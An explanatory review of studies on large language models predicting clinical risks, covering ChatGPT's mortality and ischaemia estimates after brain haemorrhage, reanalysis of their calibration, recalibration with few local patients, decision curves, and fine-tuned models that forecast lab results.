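### Predicting death from 18 measurements

Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models*, gave ChatGPT the records of 435 intensive-care patients with spontaneous bleeding inside the brain, 86 (20%) of whom died in hospital. Each record held 18 variables from the time of admission to intensive care, such as pupil reactions, coma scores and the use of drugs to raise blood pressure. ChatGPT returned a probability of death for every patient. The researchers used the public website in March 2026, when OpenAI's documentation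 listed the model as GPT-5.3 Instant.

The researchers tried four prompts. One was zero-shot, a few-shot prompt added example patients, all of whom had died, a chain-of-thought prompt asked the model to reason in steps, and the last combined the examples with the reasoning. They compared the model with XGBoost, a conventional method that combines many small decision trees. The same group had trained it on another 1,016 patients from the same three hospitals.

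XGBoost ranked the patients best, with an AUC of 0.913, compared with 0.861 to 0.874 for the four prompts. But it was tested on patients from the same source as its training data, and models of this kind often do worse at other hospitals. In *Machine learning for the prediction of in-hospital mortality* (2024), an XGBoost model for the same condition had an AUC of 0.907 in internal validation and 0.787 on patients from another hospital. *Development and Validation of an Interpretable Machine Learning‐Based Clinical Prediction Model* (2026) reports a fall from 0.840 to 0.764 for haemorrhage patients with low platelet counts. At a hospital without its own model, ChatGPT might rank patients about as well as a model developed elsewhere, but none of these studies tested that.

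### Finding overprediction in a table of thresholds

The sensitivity and specificity that Kuo and colleagues published for each method, together with the number of deaths, are enough to show that ChatGPT's risk estimates were too high. Sensitivity is the share of patients who died that scored at or above a given threshold, and specificity is the share of survivors who scored below it. Kuo and colleagues did no calibration analysis, and their warning against reading the results as direct evidence of miscalibration is too cautious.

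The number of patients at or above a threshold is

sensitivity × deaths + (1 − specificity) × survivors

For the zero-shot prompt at a threshold of 0.5, the sensitivity was 0.965 and the specificity 0.56. The predicted risk was therefore at least 50% for about 83 of the 86 patients who died and 154 of the 349 who survived, a total of 237 patients (54% of the group). Even if the predicted risk for every other patient was zero, the average would be at least 0.5 × 237/435, or 27%, when only 20% of the patients died.

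Kuo and colleagues also give the sensitivity and specificity at a threshold of 0.86, both about 0.76. Subtracting one set of counts from the other sorts the patients into three bands:

| ChatGPT's risk of death (zero-shot) | Patients | Died |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 198 | 3 (2%) |
| 50% to 85% | 88 | 18 (20%) |
| 86% or more | 149 | 65 (44%) |

The ranking was useful, since hardly anyone in the lowest band died, but the percentages were badly wrong. More than half of the patients ChatGPT gave a risk of 86% or more left hospital alive, and the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for that band's death rate is only 52%. Assigning a risk of 86% to each of the 149 patients and 50% to each of the 88 raises the minimum average predicted risk to 39%, about twice the actual death rate.

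The bands also give a minimum for the Brier score. The squared error was at least 0.86², or 0.74, for each of the 84 survivors in the top band and at least 0.25 for each of the 70 survivors in the middle band. Even if every other prediction was perfect, the score was at least 0.18. Giving all 435 patients the same 20% risk would have scored 0.16, which is better than the model's score despite its AUC of 0.874.

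For the few-shot prompt, the same calculation gives about 302 patients (69%) with a predicted risk of 50% or more. The 0.5 threshold alone implies an average predicted risk of at least 35%, and both thresholds together imply at least 47%.

| Method | AUC | Second published threshold | Patients given 50% or more | Average predicted risk (20% died) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.913 | 0.16 | 67 (15%) | 10% to 34% |
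| Zero-shot | 0.874 | 0.86 | 237 (54%) | At least 39% |
| Few-shot (all examples died) | 0.861 | 0.86 | 302 (69%) | At least 47% |
| Chain-of-thought | 0.868 | 0.88 | 200 (46%) | At least 36% |
| Few-shot and chain-of-thought | 0.864 | 0.74 | 192 (44%) | At least 30% |

The method can detect only large errors. For XGBoost it gives a range of 10% to 34%, which is consistent with good calibration but doesn't establish it. Still, it requires only the number of deaths and one or two rows of sensitivity and specificity, so a reader can apply it to many papers that don't report calibration.

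Kuo and colleagues present the second threshold as the best one for each method, chosen by the Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus one). For three of the four prompts, however, the index calculated from their figures is higher at a threshold of 0.5. With the zero-shot prompt, it is 0.525 at 0.5 and 0.516 at 0.86. The thresholds of 0.74 to 0.88 look more like the points where sensitivity and specificity are about equal. The calculations above hold for any threshold, but this is a reason not to adopt 0.86 as an optimal cut-off.

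### The same patients under different prompts

Changing the prompt barely affected the AUC but greatly affected the estimated risks. A ward that acted on any estimated risk of 50% or more would have flagged 302 patients with the few-shot prompt and 192 when that prompt also included the instruction to reason.

The examples are a likely cause, because a prompt that shows only deaths may push the model towards predicting death, a possibility Kuo and colleagues also raise. *BiasICL* (2025) similarly found that models reading medical images gave more positive answers as the share of positive examples in the prompt rose. But examples of deaths did not raise ChatGPT's risk estimates when the prompt also asked for reasoning: it gave 192 patients a risk of 50% or more with the examples and 200 without them. Reasoning may have cancelled the examples' effect, or the difference may be due to chance.

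The data are not enough to settle this because Kuo and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so any difference between two prompts includes run-to-run variation of unknown size. Each run also put all 435 patients into a single batch, so the other patients' records and the risks already generated were available to ChatGPT when it produced each new estimate. The researchers checked the number, order and format of the answers, but those checks would not show whether the model assessed each patient or applied one rough formula to the whole table.

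Batching can strongly affect individual decisions. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) had small open models judge whether comments were harmful and whether short exam answers were correct. When they reshuffled the same 2,000 items into different batches of 25, between 11% and 22% of the decisions changed, while the AUC stayed within about 0.03 of its value for items judged one at a time. Somewhat larger models changed 6% to 15% of their decisions. The figures don't transfer directly to Kuo's study, because the tasks were not clinical and Kuo's batch was 17 times as large, but they show that a stable AUC is no evidence that individual answers are stable.

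Other clinical work also finds that risks depend on how the researcher sets up the question:

- In *AI Based Clinical Decision-Making Tool for Neurologists in the Emergency Department* (2025), 24 of 250 patients died. Building a language model into a larger software framework consistently lowered its predicted risks of death, while the AUC was above 0.9 with or without the framework.
- *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry* (2026) added irrelevant facts to patients' records before asking for a risk of hospitalisation. The first five facts unsettled the scores more than any later addition.
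- One added instruction was enough to make larger models raise their risks systematically in *Aligning Probabilistic Beliefs under Informative Missingness* (2025).

A threshold that works with one prompt may therefore fail with another. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) shows this for question answering. A confidence threshold meant to keep the error rate below 10% gave an error rate of 20% when the prompt was changed to ask for reasoning. More formal wording made almost no difference, and the error rate was 8%. A hospital that changes its prompt would have to check its threshold again, even if the change looks trivial.

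### Predicting delayed cerebral ischaemia

*Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* (Ay, Tüfek Öztan and colleagues, 2026) concerns a different kind of bleeding, in which an aneurysm bursts and blood spreads around the brain. Between days 3 and 14 after the bleed, some patients develop delayed cerebral ischaemia, a loss of blood supply that can destroy more brain tissue. It is hard to predict, particularly in sedated patients, whom doctors cannot examine properly.

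The study covered 216 patients at one hospital in Antalya, Türkiye. In May 2026 the researchers asked ChatGPT, running GPT-5.5 Thinking, for each patient's risk as a whole percentage. They asked three times, first with data from day 1, then from days 1 and 3, and finally from days 1, 3 and 5. They made every request in a new chat with the memory features switched off. Two experienced intensive-care specialists assessed the same data and chose one of four risk ranges, from 0–25% to 76–100%. A separate panel of three doctors, who saw none of the predictions, decided which patients had developed ischaemia. They judged that 60 had and 141 had not, and could not decide on the other 15. The main analysis left those 15 out, so 30% of its 201 patients had ischaemia.

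| Data available | AUC, ChatGPT | AUC, the two specialists | Patients with ischaemia rated low-risk, ChatGPT | The same, the two specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 0.703 | 0.724 and 0.712 | 7 of 60 | 9 and 14 of 60 |
| Days 1 and 3 | 0.709 | 0.728 and 0.725 | 3 of 60 | 7 and 12 of 60 |
| Days 1, 3 and 5 | 0.747 | 0.764 and 0.738 | 2 of 60 | 9 and 10 of 60 |

Ay and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT's ranking was not inferior to the specialists'. They had decided beforehand to accept an AUC up to 0.10 lower, and the 95% confidence interval for each difference stayed within that margin. The margin is generous, because the specialists' AUCs were only 0.21 to 0.26 above chance, so a model could lose more than a third of that advantage and still pass. The specialists were also at a disadvantage because they used only four ranges, which left many patients tied. When the researchers sorted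 ChatGPT's percentages into the same four ranges, it no longer passed on the day 1 data. A standard score for brain swelling on the first scan had an AUC of 0.716 alone, and ChatGPT did not significantly beat it at any stage.

The apparent improvement with more data is doubtful too. Sixteen of the 60 patients already had documented ischaemia by day 5, so some of the later data described the event ChatGPT was supposed to predict. Among the 185 patients without ischaemia by then, the AUC barely changed across the three stages (0.706, 0.700 and 0.710).

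The last two columns of the table show false reassurance, meaning a low-risk rating for a patient who goes on to develop ischaemia. ChatGPT did this least often, but mainly because it gave low-risk ratings less often overall, in 22% of all assessments compared with about 40% for the specialists. Among patients who stayed free of ischaemia, it rated 31% as low-risk, while the specialists rated about 53% as low-risk. Whether giving fewer low-risk ratings is an advantage depends on how the harm of a missed case compares with the cost of extra scans and closer monitoring.

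### How good the calibration was

Unlike Kuo and colleagues, Ay and colleagues reported calibration properly:

| Data available | Intercept (95% interval) | Slope (95% interval) | Brier score | Approximate average risk (30% had the event) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | −0.04 (−0.36 to 0.29) | 0.81 (0.44 to 1.18) | 0.187 | 31% |
| Days 1 and 3 | −0.24 (−0.57 to 0.09) | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.29) | 0.189 | 34% |
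| Days 1, 3 and 5 | −0.35 (−0.68 to −0.02) | 0.97 (0.59 to 1.35) | 0.183 | 36% |

The average predicted risks were not published, but the intercepts imply roughly the values in the last column. On day 1 the average prediction was almost exactly right. By day 5 the predicted risks were somewhat too high, and the interval for the intercept excludes zero. An intercept of −0.35 means the predicted odds should be about 30% lower, so a patient given a 35% risk would have a risk of about 28%. The ends of the interval correspond to 21% and 35%.

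ChatGPT's overestimate was probably larger for the 185 patients who had no ischaemia by day 5. Of these, 24% developed it later. Even if ChatGPT had given a risk of 100% to all 16 patients who already had ischaemia, its average for the other 185 would have been about 31%.

All three slopes are compatible with the ideal value of 1, but the intervals are wide. The day 1 interval includes 0.5, a slope that would mean the predicted risks were far too extreme. Sixty events are enough to rule out gross miscalibration like that in Kuo's data, but not to show that the percentages are accurate for patients at high or low risk.

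Giving all 201 patients the average risk of 30% would have produced a Brier score of 0.209. ChatGPT's scores of 0.183 to 0.189 are 10% to 13% lower, a modest gain. Ay and colleagues give no intervals for these scores, so the gain could be smaller or even absent. Another haemorrhage study, with 175 patients, shows how uncertain such a gain can be. In *Multimodal GPT-5 for Predicting Poor Functional Outcomes After Intracerebral Hemorrhage*, Matsumoto, Ishihara and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4.1's Brier score was 13% better than the score from using the average risk, with a 95% interval from 15% worse to 33% better.

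ChatGPT's answers were stable. When the researchers repeated the requests for 20 patients, its risk estimates differed by 3.9 percentage points on average. Its stated confidence was of little use, as with the meal photographs. That confidence averaged about 74% for correct predictions and 73% for wrong ones, and about a quarter of the predictions made with at least 75% confidence were wrong.

### Why the percentages fitted better in Antalya

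Ay and colleagues assessed each patient in a separate chat, whereas Kuo and colleagues put all of theirs into one batch. This could explain why their results differed, but separate requests do not guarantee good calibration. Matsumoto and colleagues also sent one patient per request, with scan images as well as clinical data, and asked GPT-5 for the risk of significant disability or death at discharge. The AUC was 0.85, as good as that of a conventional model trained at the same hospital. Yet GPT-5's Brier score was 17% worse than the score from predicting the average risk for every patient, with an interval from 58% worse to 10% better. This time the predicted risks were too low; 79% of the patients had a poor outcome.

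That result suggests another explanation: language models lack information about how common an outcome is in a particular group of patients. Their risk estimates would then be too high where the event is rare, too low where it is common, and about right where the local rate happens to be close to the model's usual estimate. The three haemorrhage studies fit this pattern, with event rates of 20%, 30% and 79%. So do the results that Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026) report in *MedJev* for a small open model tested on American hospital records. The model's average predicted risk of death was 31%, but 2.6% of the patients died. The typical gap between predicted and actual risk was 29 percentage points for death, 27 for readmission (which happened to 20.5% of patients) and only 8 for an outcome that happened to 45%. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025)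 likewise found, across 31 datasets, that models often get the overall scale of risks wrong while ranking cases well.

If this explanation is right, the good calibration in Antalya was partly luck, and the same prompt could fail at a hospital where ischaemia is half as common. The explanation does not easily account for all of Kuo's data, though. We might expect a model that lacked only the local death rate to give middling risks, but ChatGPT gave a third of the patients a risk of 86% or more.

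Several other differences could have contributed. Ay and colleagues used a model that reasons before it answers. In Kuo's study, asking for reasoning reduced the number of patients with an estimated risk above 50%, but the average estimate remained at least 30% to 36%. Ay and colleagues asked for a percentage probability, while Kuo and colleagues describe asking for a "relative" likelihood of death, which could have led a model to spread patients over the whole scale. The data on the Antalya patients included scan scores and, in the later stages, several days of laboratory results.

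Ay and colleagues excluded 13 people who died or were declared brain-dead before day 5, and the 15 undecided cases were also among the sickest. The calibration figures therefore cover patients who survived the first days, and adding the others could move the intercept in either direction.

The two studies differ in all these ways at once, so comparing them cannot show which differences mattered. Researchers could separate the effects of the model, the batch and the prompt by sending data from Kuo's 435 patients to both models, one at a time and in a single batch, with identical wording and several repeats. To test the effect of the event rate, they would have to use the same model and prompt at hospitals where the outcome is rarer or more common.

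## Correcting risk estimates with a small number of local patients

A language model that ranks patients well can still estimate their risks too high or too low, as ChatGPT did in the study by Kuo and colleagues. A hospital can use its own past patients to help correct this. It can put their records into the prompt as examples and use their outcomes to recalibrate the model's risks. With thousands of past patients, it could train a conventional model instead, but for a rare disease it may have only ten, twenty or fifty.

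Bigan and Dufour (2026) tested this situation in *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning*. Both are shareholders of TinyPred, a Paris company that develops predictive models, and they had no outside funding.

### Predicting outcomes from ten patients

They used three public datasets:

| Outcome to predict | Patients | With the outcome | Variables per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
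| Death within 30 days in emergency patients with sepsis | 1,205 | 191 (16%) | 20 |
| Spread of gastric cancer to the lymph nodes | 462 | 258 (56%) | 8 |
| Acute promyelocytic leukaemia, as opposed to acute myeloid leukaemia | 584 | 72 (12%) | 10 |

All three datasets were released after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised the outcomes. From each dataset the researchers drew nine separate training sets of 10, 20 or 50 patients and tested the predictions on 400 others.

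GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, both released in 2024, received a prompt containing the training patients' data and outcomes, followed by one new patient's data. They answered with a single word or label, such as "dies" or "survives", and the probability of that answer's tokens served as the risk estimate. The conventional methods were logistic regression, two methods that combine decision trees, and two neural networks pretrained on artificial tables of numbers, TabPFN and TabICL.

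With ten training patients, the language models' average AUCs ranged from 0.78 to 0.94, about what the conventional methods reached with 50 patients. Their advantage over every conventional method was statistically significant with ten patients in all three datasets, and with 20 in the sepsis and gastric cancer datasets.

The advantage came from medical knowledge in the models' original training. When the researchers replaced the variable names with codes such as "C0", rescaled the values and removed every mention of medicine, the language models did no better than the conventional methods. Removing only the units made no difference. Swapping the variable names, so that each value had the wrong label, hurt performance for sepsis and leukaemia but hardly for gastric cancer, where a value such as "T1a" is recognisable as a tumour stage without its label.

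### Token probabilities and stated percentages

The ranking was good, but the risk estimates were very poor. Almost all were close to 0 or 1, so the Brier scores were bad. This may be partly because the researchers read the risks from token probabilities instead of asking for a percentage.

Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, compared token probabilities with stated percentages on a non-clinical task, predicting from American census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. They tested 17 models with their software package, folktexts. To measure calibration error, they sorted people into ten bands by predicted probability and averaged the gap between the mean prediction and the actual rate in each band, weighted by the number of people in the band. For GPT-4o mini, this error was 0.24 with token probabilities and 0.05 with stated percentages.

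Token probabilities were usually too extreme in models trained to follow instructions, as chatbots are, and clustered too close to 50% in the versions without that training. Stated percentages mostly reduced the overconfidence of the instruction-trained models, but not reliably. For Llama 3 70B, the error fell only from 0.27 to 0.25.

Stated percentages ranked patients slightly worse for most models, though. GPT-4o mini's AUC, for example, fell from 0.85 to 0.83. *TRIAGE* (2026), which concerns risk prediction from medical time series, cites a 2024 comparison of six open models on five medical datasets in which stated probabilities also ranked patients worse. The gap was larger for smaller models and for datasets where one outcome was much rarer than the other.

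A hospital that can recalibrate should therefore probably start from token probabilities, if the provider reveals them, because recalibration can correct the overall level of the risk estimates but can't recover lost information about which patients are at higher risk. A hospital with no known outcomes may do better to use the percentage the model states, although Kuo's results show how wrong that percentage can be.

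### Platt, isotonic and beta recalibration

All three methods use patients with known outcomes to fit a curve that corrects the model's risk estimates, then apply that curve to new patients.

*Platt recalibration* fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers:

log-odds of the corrected risk = a + b × score

The score can be the model's risk or its log-odds. With log-odds, this is the same line that gives the calibration intercept and slope, so it can be used both to measure miscalibration and to correct the risks. The software finds the values of a and b that make the observed outcomes most probable.

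*Isotonic recalibration* assumes only that a higher model risk should never mean a lower corrected risk. An invented example with eight patients shows the steps:

| Patient | Model's risk | Had the event? | Corrected risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | No | 0% |
| 2 | 5% | No | 0% |
| 3 | 10% | Yes | 33% |
| 4 | 30% | No | 33% |
| 5 | 70% | No | 33% |
| 6 | 90% | Yes | 50% |
| 7 | 95% | No | 50% |
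| 8 | 98% | Yes | 100% |

1. Sort the patients by the model's risk and write 1 for an event and 0 for no event. This gives 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1.
2. Wherever a value is followed by a lower one, merge the two and replace both with their average. Patients 3 and 4 become ½ and ½.
3. Repeat until the values never fall. Patient 5's 0 is lower than ½, so it joins patients 3 and 4, and all three become ⅓. Patients 6 and 7 become ½.
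4. Give a new patient the corrected risk that belongs to their model risk, so someone at 93% gets 50%.

The average risk falls from 50% to 37.5%, which matches the three events in eight patients.

*Beta recalibration* uses a curve with three adjustable numbers:

log-odds of the corrected risk = c + a × ln(p) − b × ln(1 − p)

Here p is the model's risk estimate. If a and b are equal, the result is Platt recalibration applied to log-odds. If they differ, the curve can correct low and high risks by different amounts, which helps when a model is overconfident at only one end.

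None of these methods improves the ranking. As long as the curve rises, Platt and beta recalibration leave the AUC unchanged, just as dividing every risk by 100 does. Isotonic recalibration creates ties, and each tied pair counts as half a correctly ranked pair. In the eight-patient example, the AUC appears to rise from 0.73 to 0.83 only because the method gave the same risk to patients who were in the wrong order. On Bigan and Dufour's test patients, the ties lowered the AUC slightly.

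### Whether the corrected risks lead to better decisions

After recalibration, the language models' Brier scores were about as good as those of the best conventional methods. But the Brier score does not show whether a doctor would make better decisions with the corrected risks. For that, Bigan and Dufour used decision curves, which plot a model's *net benefit* over a range of treatment thresholds. If a doctor treats everyone whose risk is at least t, then

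net benefit = (treated patients with the event)/n − (treated patients without it)/n × t/(1 − t)

where n is the total number of patients. The last factor expresses the doctor's own trade-off. Treating at a risk of 20% implies that treating one patient who needs it is worth treating four who do not, since 0.2/0.8 is a quarter.

Suppose that 16 of 100 sepsis patients will die, and a model gives 40 of the 100 a risk of 20% or more, including 12 of the 16 who will die. The model's net benefit at that threshold is 0.12 − 0.28 × ¼, or 0.05. Treating everyone would give 0.16 − 0.84 × ¼, or −0.05, and treating nobody always gives zero.

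Suppose recalibration compresses all the risks to between 14% and 18%. The order of the patients and the average risk are fine, and the Brier score is close to the 0.134 that predicting 16% for every patient would give. But no patient's risk reaches the 20% threshold, so the net benefit is zero.

Platt recalibration caused this kind of squeezing in the study. For gastric cancer and leukaemia, it lowered the net benefit below that of the uncorrected risks. This may be because Platt's original method softens the outcomes in small samples, counting a single positive case as ⅔ instead of 1. Isotonic and beta recalibration both gave clearly higher net benefit, and the researchers preferred beta because it avoids ties.

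The language models also had a higher net benefit than the conventional models, but the comparison was uneven because the researchers did not recalibrate the conventional models. They had also trained three of the five conventional models to give extra weight to the rarer outcome, which tends to make predicted risks for that outcome too high. Bigan and Dufour acknowledge that recalibration might have improved the conventional models' results.

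### When only one or two patients had the event

A training set of ten sepsis or leukaemia patients contains only one or two positive cases. To recalibrate, the researchers predicted each training patient's outcome using only the other nine as examples in the prompt. If the patient left out was the only positive case, the prompt contained no positive examples, so they set the probability to 0.5, a choice they call arbitrary.

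The correction then depends on nine real probabilities for negative cases and one invented probability for the positive case, so it contains no information about the risks the model predicts for patients who have the event.

With so few patients, a single one can substantially change the result of isotonic recalibration. If all nine negative patients have model risks near zero, everyone at 50% or more gets a corrected risk of 100%. If one of the nine has a model risk of 99%, that patient is merged with the positive case, and the corrected risk for future patients near the top of the scale is 50%. Platt recalibration can instead reverse the ranking of patients, because the best-fitting b may be negative if the only positive case has a low model risk.

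Real hospitals would also face the problem of unrepresentative samples, which the researchers avoided by choosing every training set so that its share of positive cases matched the full dataset's as closely as possible. A random sample of ten sepsis patients would include no deaths about 18% of the time and three or more about 20% of the time. A correction based on either kind of sample would be fitted to the wrong death rate.

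A hospital could adjust only the intercept, using the death rate from its wider records, which requires one number instead of two or three. This would help if the predicted risks were all too high, or all too low, by a similar amount. It would do little for token probabilities near 0 and 1, since halving the odds of a 99.9% risk lowers it only to 99.8%.

### Average performance and a single training set

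Bigan and Dufour calculated two kinds of interval for the AUC. Their 95% confidence interval is for the average AUC over the nine training sets. Their "prediction interval" is for the AUC from one randomly chosen training set and its test patients. (Elsewhere in this subject, a prediction interval usually describes one patient's value, but here the new case is a whole experiment.)

If the AUC varied between training sets with a standard deviation of 0.09, the average over nine independent training sets would have a standard error of 0.09/√9, or 0.03. Ignoring variation between test patients, the confidence interval would extend about 0.06 either side of the average, compared with about 0.18 for a single training set. A researcher comparing methods in general can use the narrower interval, but a hospital with ten patients has only one training set and needs the wider one.

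The AUC varied roughly 2 to 15 times as much between training sets for the conventional methods as for the language models. The prediction intervals were therefore wider for the conventional methods, but the confidence intervals were similarly wide for both kinds of model because averaging over nine training sets removes most of the variation. With a few training sets, a conventional method matched or beat the language models, but a hospital could not know in advance that it had one of those sets.

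The same reasoning is less favourable to the language models when applied to calibration. With beta recalibration, GPT-4o's average calibration curve was reasonably good, but the curves from individual training sets differed substantially. Larger training sets raised the average net benefit only slightly, but made net benefit much more consistent from one training set to the next.

The hospital would also struggle to find out which curve it had, because with only 20 patients it could spare almost none to test the correction. The study had 400 patients on which to test each correction. Bigan and Dufour suggest that other hospitals could test the model on their own patients, but a good result there would not show that the risks fit the first hospital.

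### Comparisons with more local data

Conventional models do better when local data are plentiful. *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks* compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with boosted decision trees trained on local records, using one dataset of 28,880 records and another of 393,576. The tasks were to predict discharge within 24 hours and transfer from the emergency department to intensive care within 24 hours.

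| Model | AUC, discharge | Brier score, discharge | AUC, intensive care | Brier score, intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.537 | 0.384 | 0.517 | 0.060 |
| GPT-4 | 0.629 | 0.251 | 0.602 | 0.219 |
| GPT-4 with five example patients | 0.638 | 0.246 | 0.610 | 0.152 |
| Locally trained trees | 0.847 | 0.134 | 0.894 | 0.042 |

Giving every patient a 50% risk always produces a Brier score of exactly 0.25, so GPT-4's risk estimates for discharge were about as useful as giving everyone that same risk. For intensive care, GPT-3.5 ranked patients barely better than chance, even though its Brier score was 0.060 and GPT-4's was 0.219 (lower is better). This is probably because few patients went to intensive care and GPT-3.5 gave nearly everyone a very low risk. The researchers treat the Brier score as a measure of calibration, but a low score for a rare event may mean only that the model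 rarely predicts it.

Both GPT models are now old, and newer ones rank patients much better. *ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 large language models with 11 conventional models and five smaller language models of an older type. Using notes from the first 24 hours in hospital, DeepSeek-R1 predicted death with an AUC of 0.908 without extra training, while the best of the smaller language models reached 0.880 after fine-tuning. The test set had only 200 patients, 20 of whom died, so chance could easily account for that difference. AUCs reached 0.979 with discharge summaries, but these results are weaker evidence of prediction because doctors write the summaries after the outcome. The researchers deleted words such as "deceased" but acknowledge that other clues remain.

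Results on structured records resemble Bigan and Dufour's. GPT-4o, with example cases in the prompt, identified deaths with an AUC of 0.860, compared with 0.800 for the best conventional model trained on ten patients and 0.943 for the best trained on all the data. The task was again retrospective because the records covered the whole hospital stay. On a simpler dataset of COVID-19 patients, a conventional model trained on ten patients reached 0.994, so the language models could hardly have done better.

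Zhu and colleagues measured only how well the models separated patients with and without the outcome. Their results therefore support using newer language models to rank patients by risk when local data are scarce, but do not show whether the predicted percentages are accurate.

### Predicting success before any outcomes are known

A hospital might want to judge from a model's answers alone whether the model suits a new task. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* examined whether this is possible, using 316 prediction tasks from 31 datasets, some of them medical. The best single signal was how widely a model's risk estimates varied across the people in a dataset. Over the 31 main tasks, this spread accounted for about 60% of the variation in GPT-4o's AUC, but only 27% for a small Llama model. GPT-4o mini had an average AUC of 0.84 on tasks where its risk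 estimates had a standard deviation of at least 0.4, compared with 0.72 over all tasks.

Asking a model to rate its own skill at a task worked less well, and the smaller models' ratings had almost no relation to their results. Success at one task was also a poor guide to success at another on the same records. For GPT-4o mini, differences between datasets explained only 19% of the variation in AUC, so a model that predicts death well from a hospital's records may predict readmission badly from them.

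The spread of a model's predicted risks can indicate how well it ranks patients, but not how well calibrated the risks are. GPT-4o mini tended to rank best when its risks clustered near 0 and 1, the same pattern that gave poor Brier scores in Bigan and Dufour's study. A hospital could use the spread to discard unpromising tasks, but it would still need known outcomes to check and correct the percentages. The researchers also recommend testing on such data before any consequential use.

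### Training a model to give calibrated risks

Developers can build calibration into training if they have many labelled patients and access to a model's internals. *CURA* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned small clinical language models on discharge summaries from one American hospital. It then trained 32 small classifiers on the model's internal representation of each summary and averaged their predictions.

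An addition to the training objective penalised confident but wrong predictions. A second addition pulled each patient's risk towards the event rate among the 100 or 200 patients with the most similar summaries, so a patient who survived, but whose closest matches often died, had a training target slightly above zero.

With a model called BioGPT, CURA lowered the Brier score on all five tasks and left the AUC the same or slightly better. The event rates that the researchers published, however, permit a comparison with a much simpler forecast, in which every patient gets the average risk:

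| Outcome | Event rate | Brier score, standard training | Brier score, CURA | Brier score, same risk for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 7 days of discharge | 0.88% | 0.032 | 0.015 | 0.009 |
| Death within 30 days of discharge | 2.87% | 0.064 | 0.038 | 0.028 |
| Death in hospital | 1.71% | 0.044 | 0.029 | 0.017 |
| More than a day in intensive care | 2.50% | 0.105 | 0.085 | 0.024 |
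| Discharge within 12 hours | 0.74% | 0.018 | 0.010 | 0.007 |

The simple forecast did better than CURA in every comparison, even though CURA's AUC for death within seven days was 0.892. This is probably because the training gave extra weight to the rare events, which raises everyone's predicted risk. Ordinary recalibration might correct much of this, and the more than 140,000 hospital stays for each task included plenty of events to fit it. The researchers compared CURA with two methods that average several predictions, but not with Platt or isotonic recalibration.

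Wang and colleagues also report less false reassurance on four of the five tasks. They counted patients who had the event even though their predicted risk and uncertainty were both below 0.1. But they calculated uncertainty from the risk alone, so both conditions hold only when the risk is below about 1.3%. Any method that raises all predicted risks will put fewer patients below that threshold. In a fairer comparison, where each method cleared the same share of patients without a doctor's review, CURA missed fewer deaths within seven days over most of the range of shares.

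## Forecasting a patient's future test results

Laboratories will measure most patients' next blood counts anyway, so anyone who forecasts one can soon check it against the true value. Old records already contain the outcomes for a vast number of such forecasts, and developers can fine-tune a language model on them. The resulting models are the strongest evidence that language models can work as numerical regressors.

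Three of these models, DT-GPT, Genie Digital Twin and OphthaDT, come from overlapping teams at the drug company Roche and its academic partners. Roche co-owns a patent on the method. The teams call the models "digital twins", meaning virtual copies of patients that researchers can use to simulate the course of a disease.

### Turning a record into text

DT-GPT came first, in 2025. Makarov, Bordukova and colleagues, in *Large language models forecast patient health trajectories enabling digital twins*, built it from BioMistral, an open medical language model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). The method has four steps:

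1. A template writes out the patient's visits in date order, with drugs, diagnoses and test results. It skips anything nobody measured, whereas many conventional methods need an invented value to fill each gap.
2. The template adds the patient's demographic data, the dates to forecast and an instruction.
3. During fine-tuning, the model also receives the values measured on those dates, and the training makes that text more probable.
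4. For a new patient, the model writes 30 separate forecasts, and the software averages them date by date.

Skipping missing values is convenient because 94.4% of the possible entries in the lung cancer records were empty. The third step uses the standard training objective, despite its drawbacks for numbers.

Makarov and colleagues tested DT-GPT on three datasets. To compare errors across different blood tests, they divided each mean absolute error by the test's standard deviation, so an error of 0.55 means forecasts were off by 0.55 standard deviations on average. The errors below are averages over all the values forecast for each dataset.

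| | Lung cancer | Intensive care | Alzheimer's disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 16,496 | 35,131 | 1,140 |
| Values to forecast | Six blood tests | Breathing rate, oxygen saturation, magnesium | Three cognitive scores |
| How far ahead | 13 weeks | 24 hours | 24 months |
| BioMistral without fine-tuning | 1.06 | 0.84 | 1.23 |
| Qwen3-32B without fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Repeating the last known value | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
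| Best conventional method | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| DT-GPT | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| DT-GPT's improvement on the best conventional method | 3.4% | 1.3% | 1.8% |

Fine-tuning greatly reduced forecasting errors. Without it, BioMistral was much worse than repeating the last known value. DT-GPT, the fine-tuned version of the same model, had errors 48%, 29% and 61% lower than BioMistral's on the three datasets. Qwen3-32B, a general model more than four times as large, did only about as well as repeating the last value, and DT-GPT's errors were 20% to 23% lower than Qwen's. A stronger general model might do better without fine-tuning, but researchers would have to show that it beats repeating the last value.

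DT-GPT's advantage over conventional methods is much smaller. It was statistically significant for lung cancer and intensive care, but no significant result was reported for Alzheimer's disease. If haemoglobin has a standard deviation of 2 g/dL among lung cancer patients, the average error was about 0.88 g/dL for DT-GPT and 0.91 g/dL for LightGBM, a conventional method that combines decision trees. Laboratories usually report haemoglobin to the nearest 0.1 g/dL, so doctors would not notice a difference of 0.03. For lung cancer, LightGBM achieved almost nine-tenths of DT-GPT's improvement over repeating the last value. Accuracy is therefore a weak reason to choose DT-GPT, though a hospital might still prefer it because it can handle gaps and misspellings in the record.

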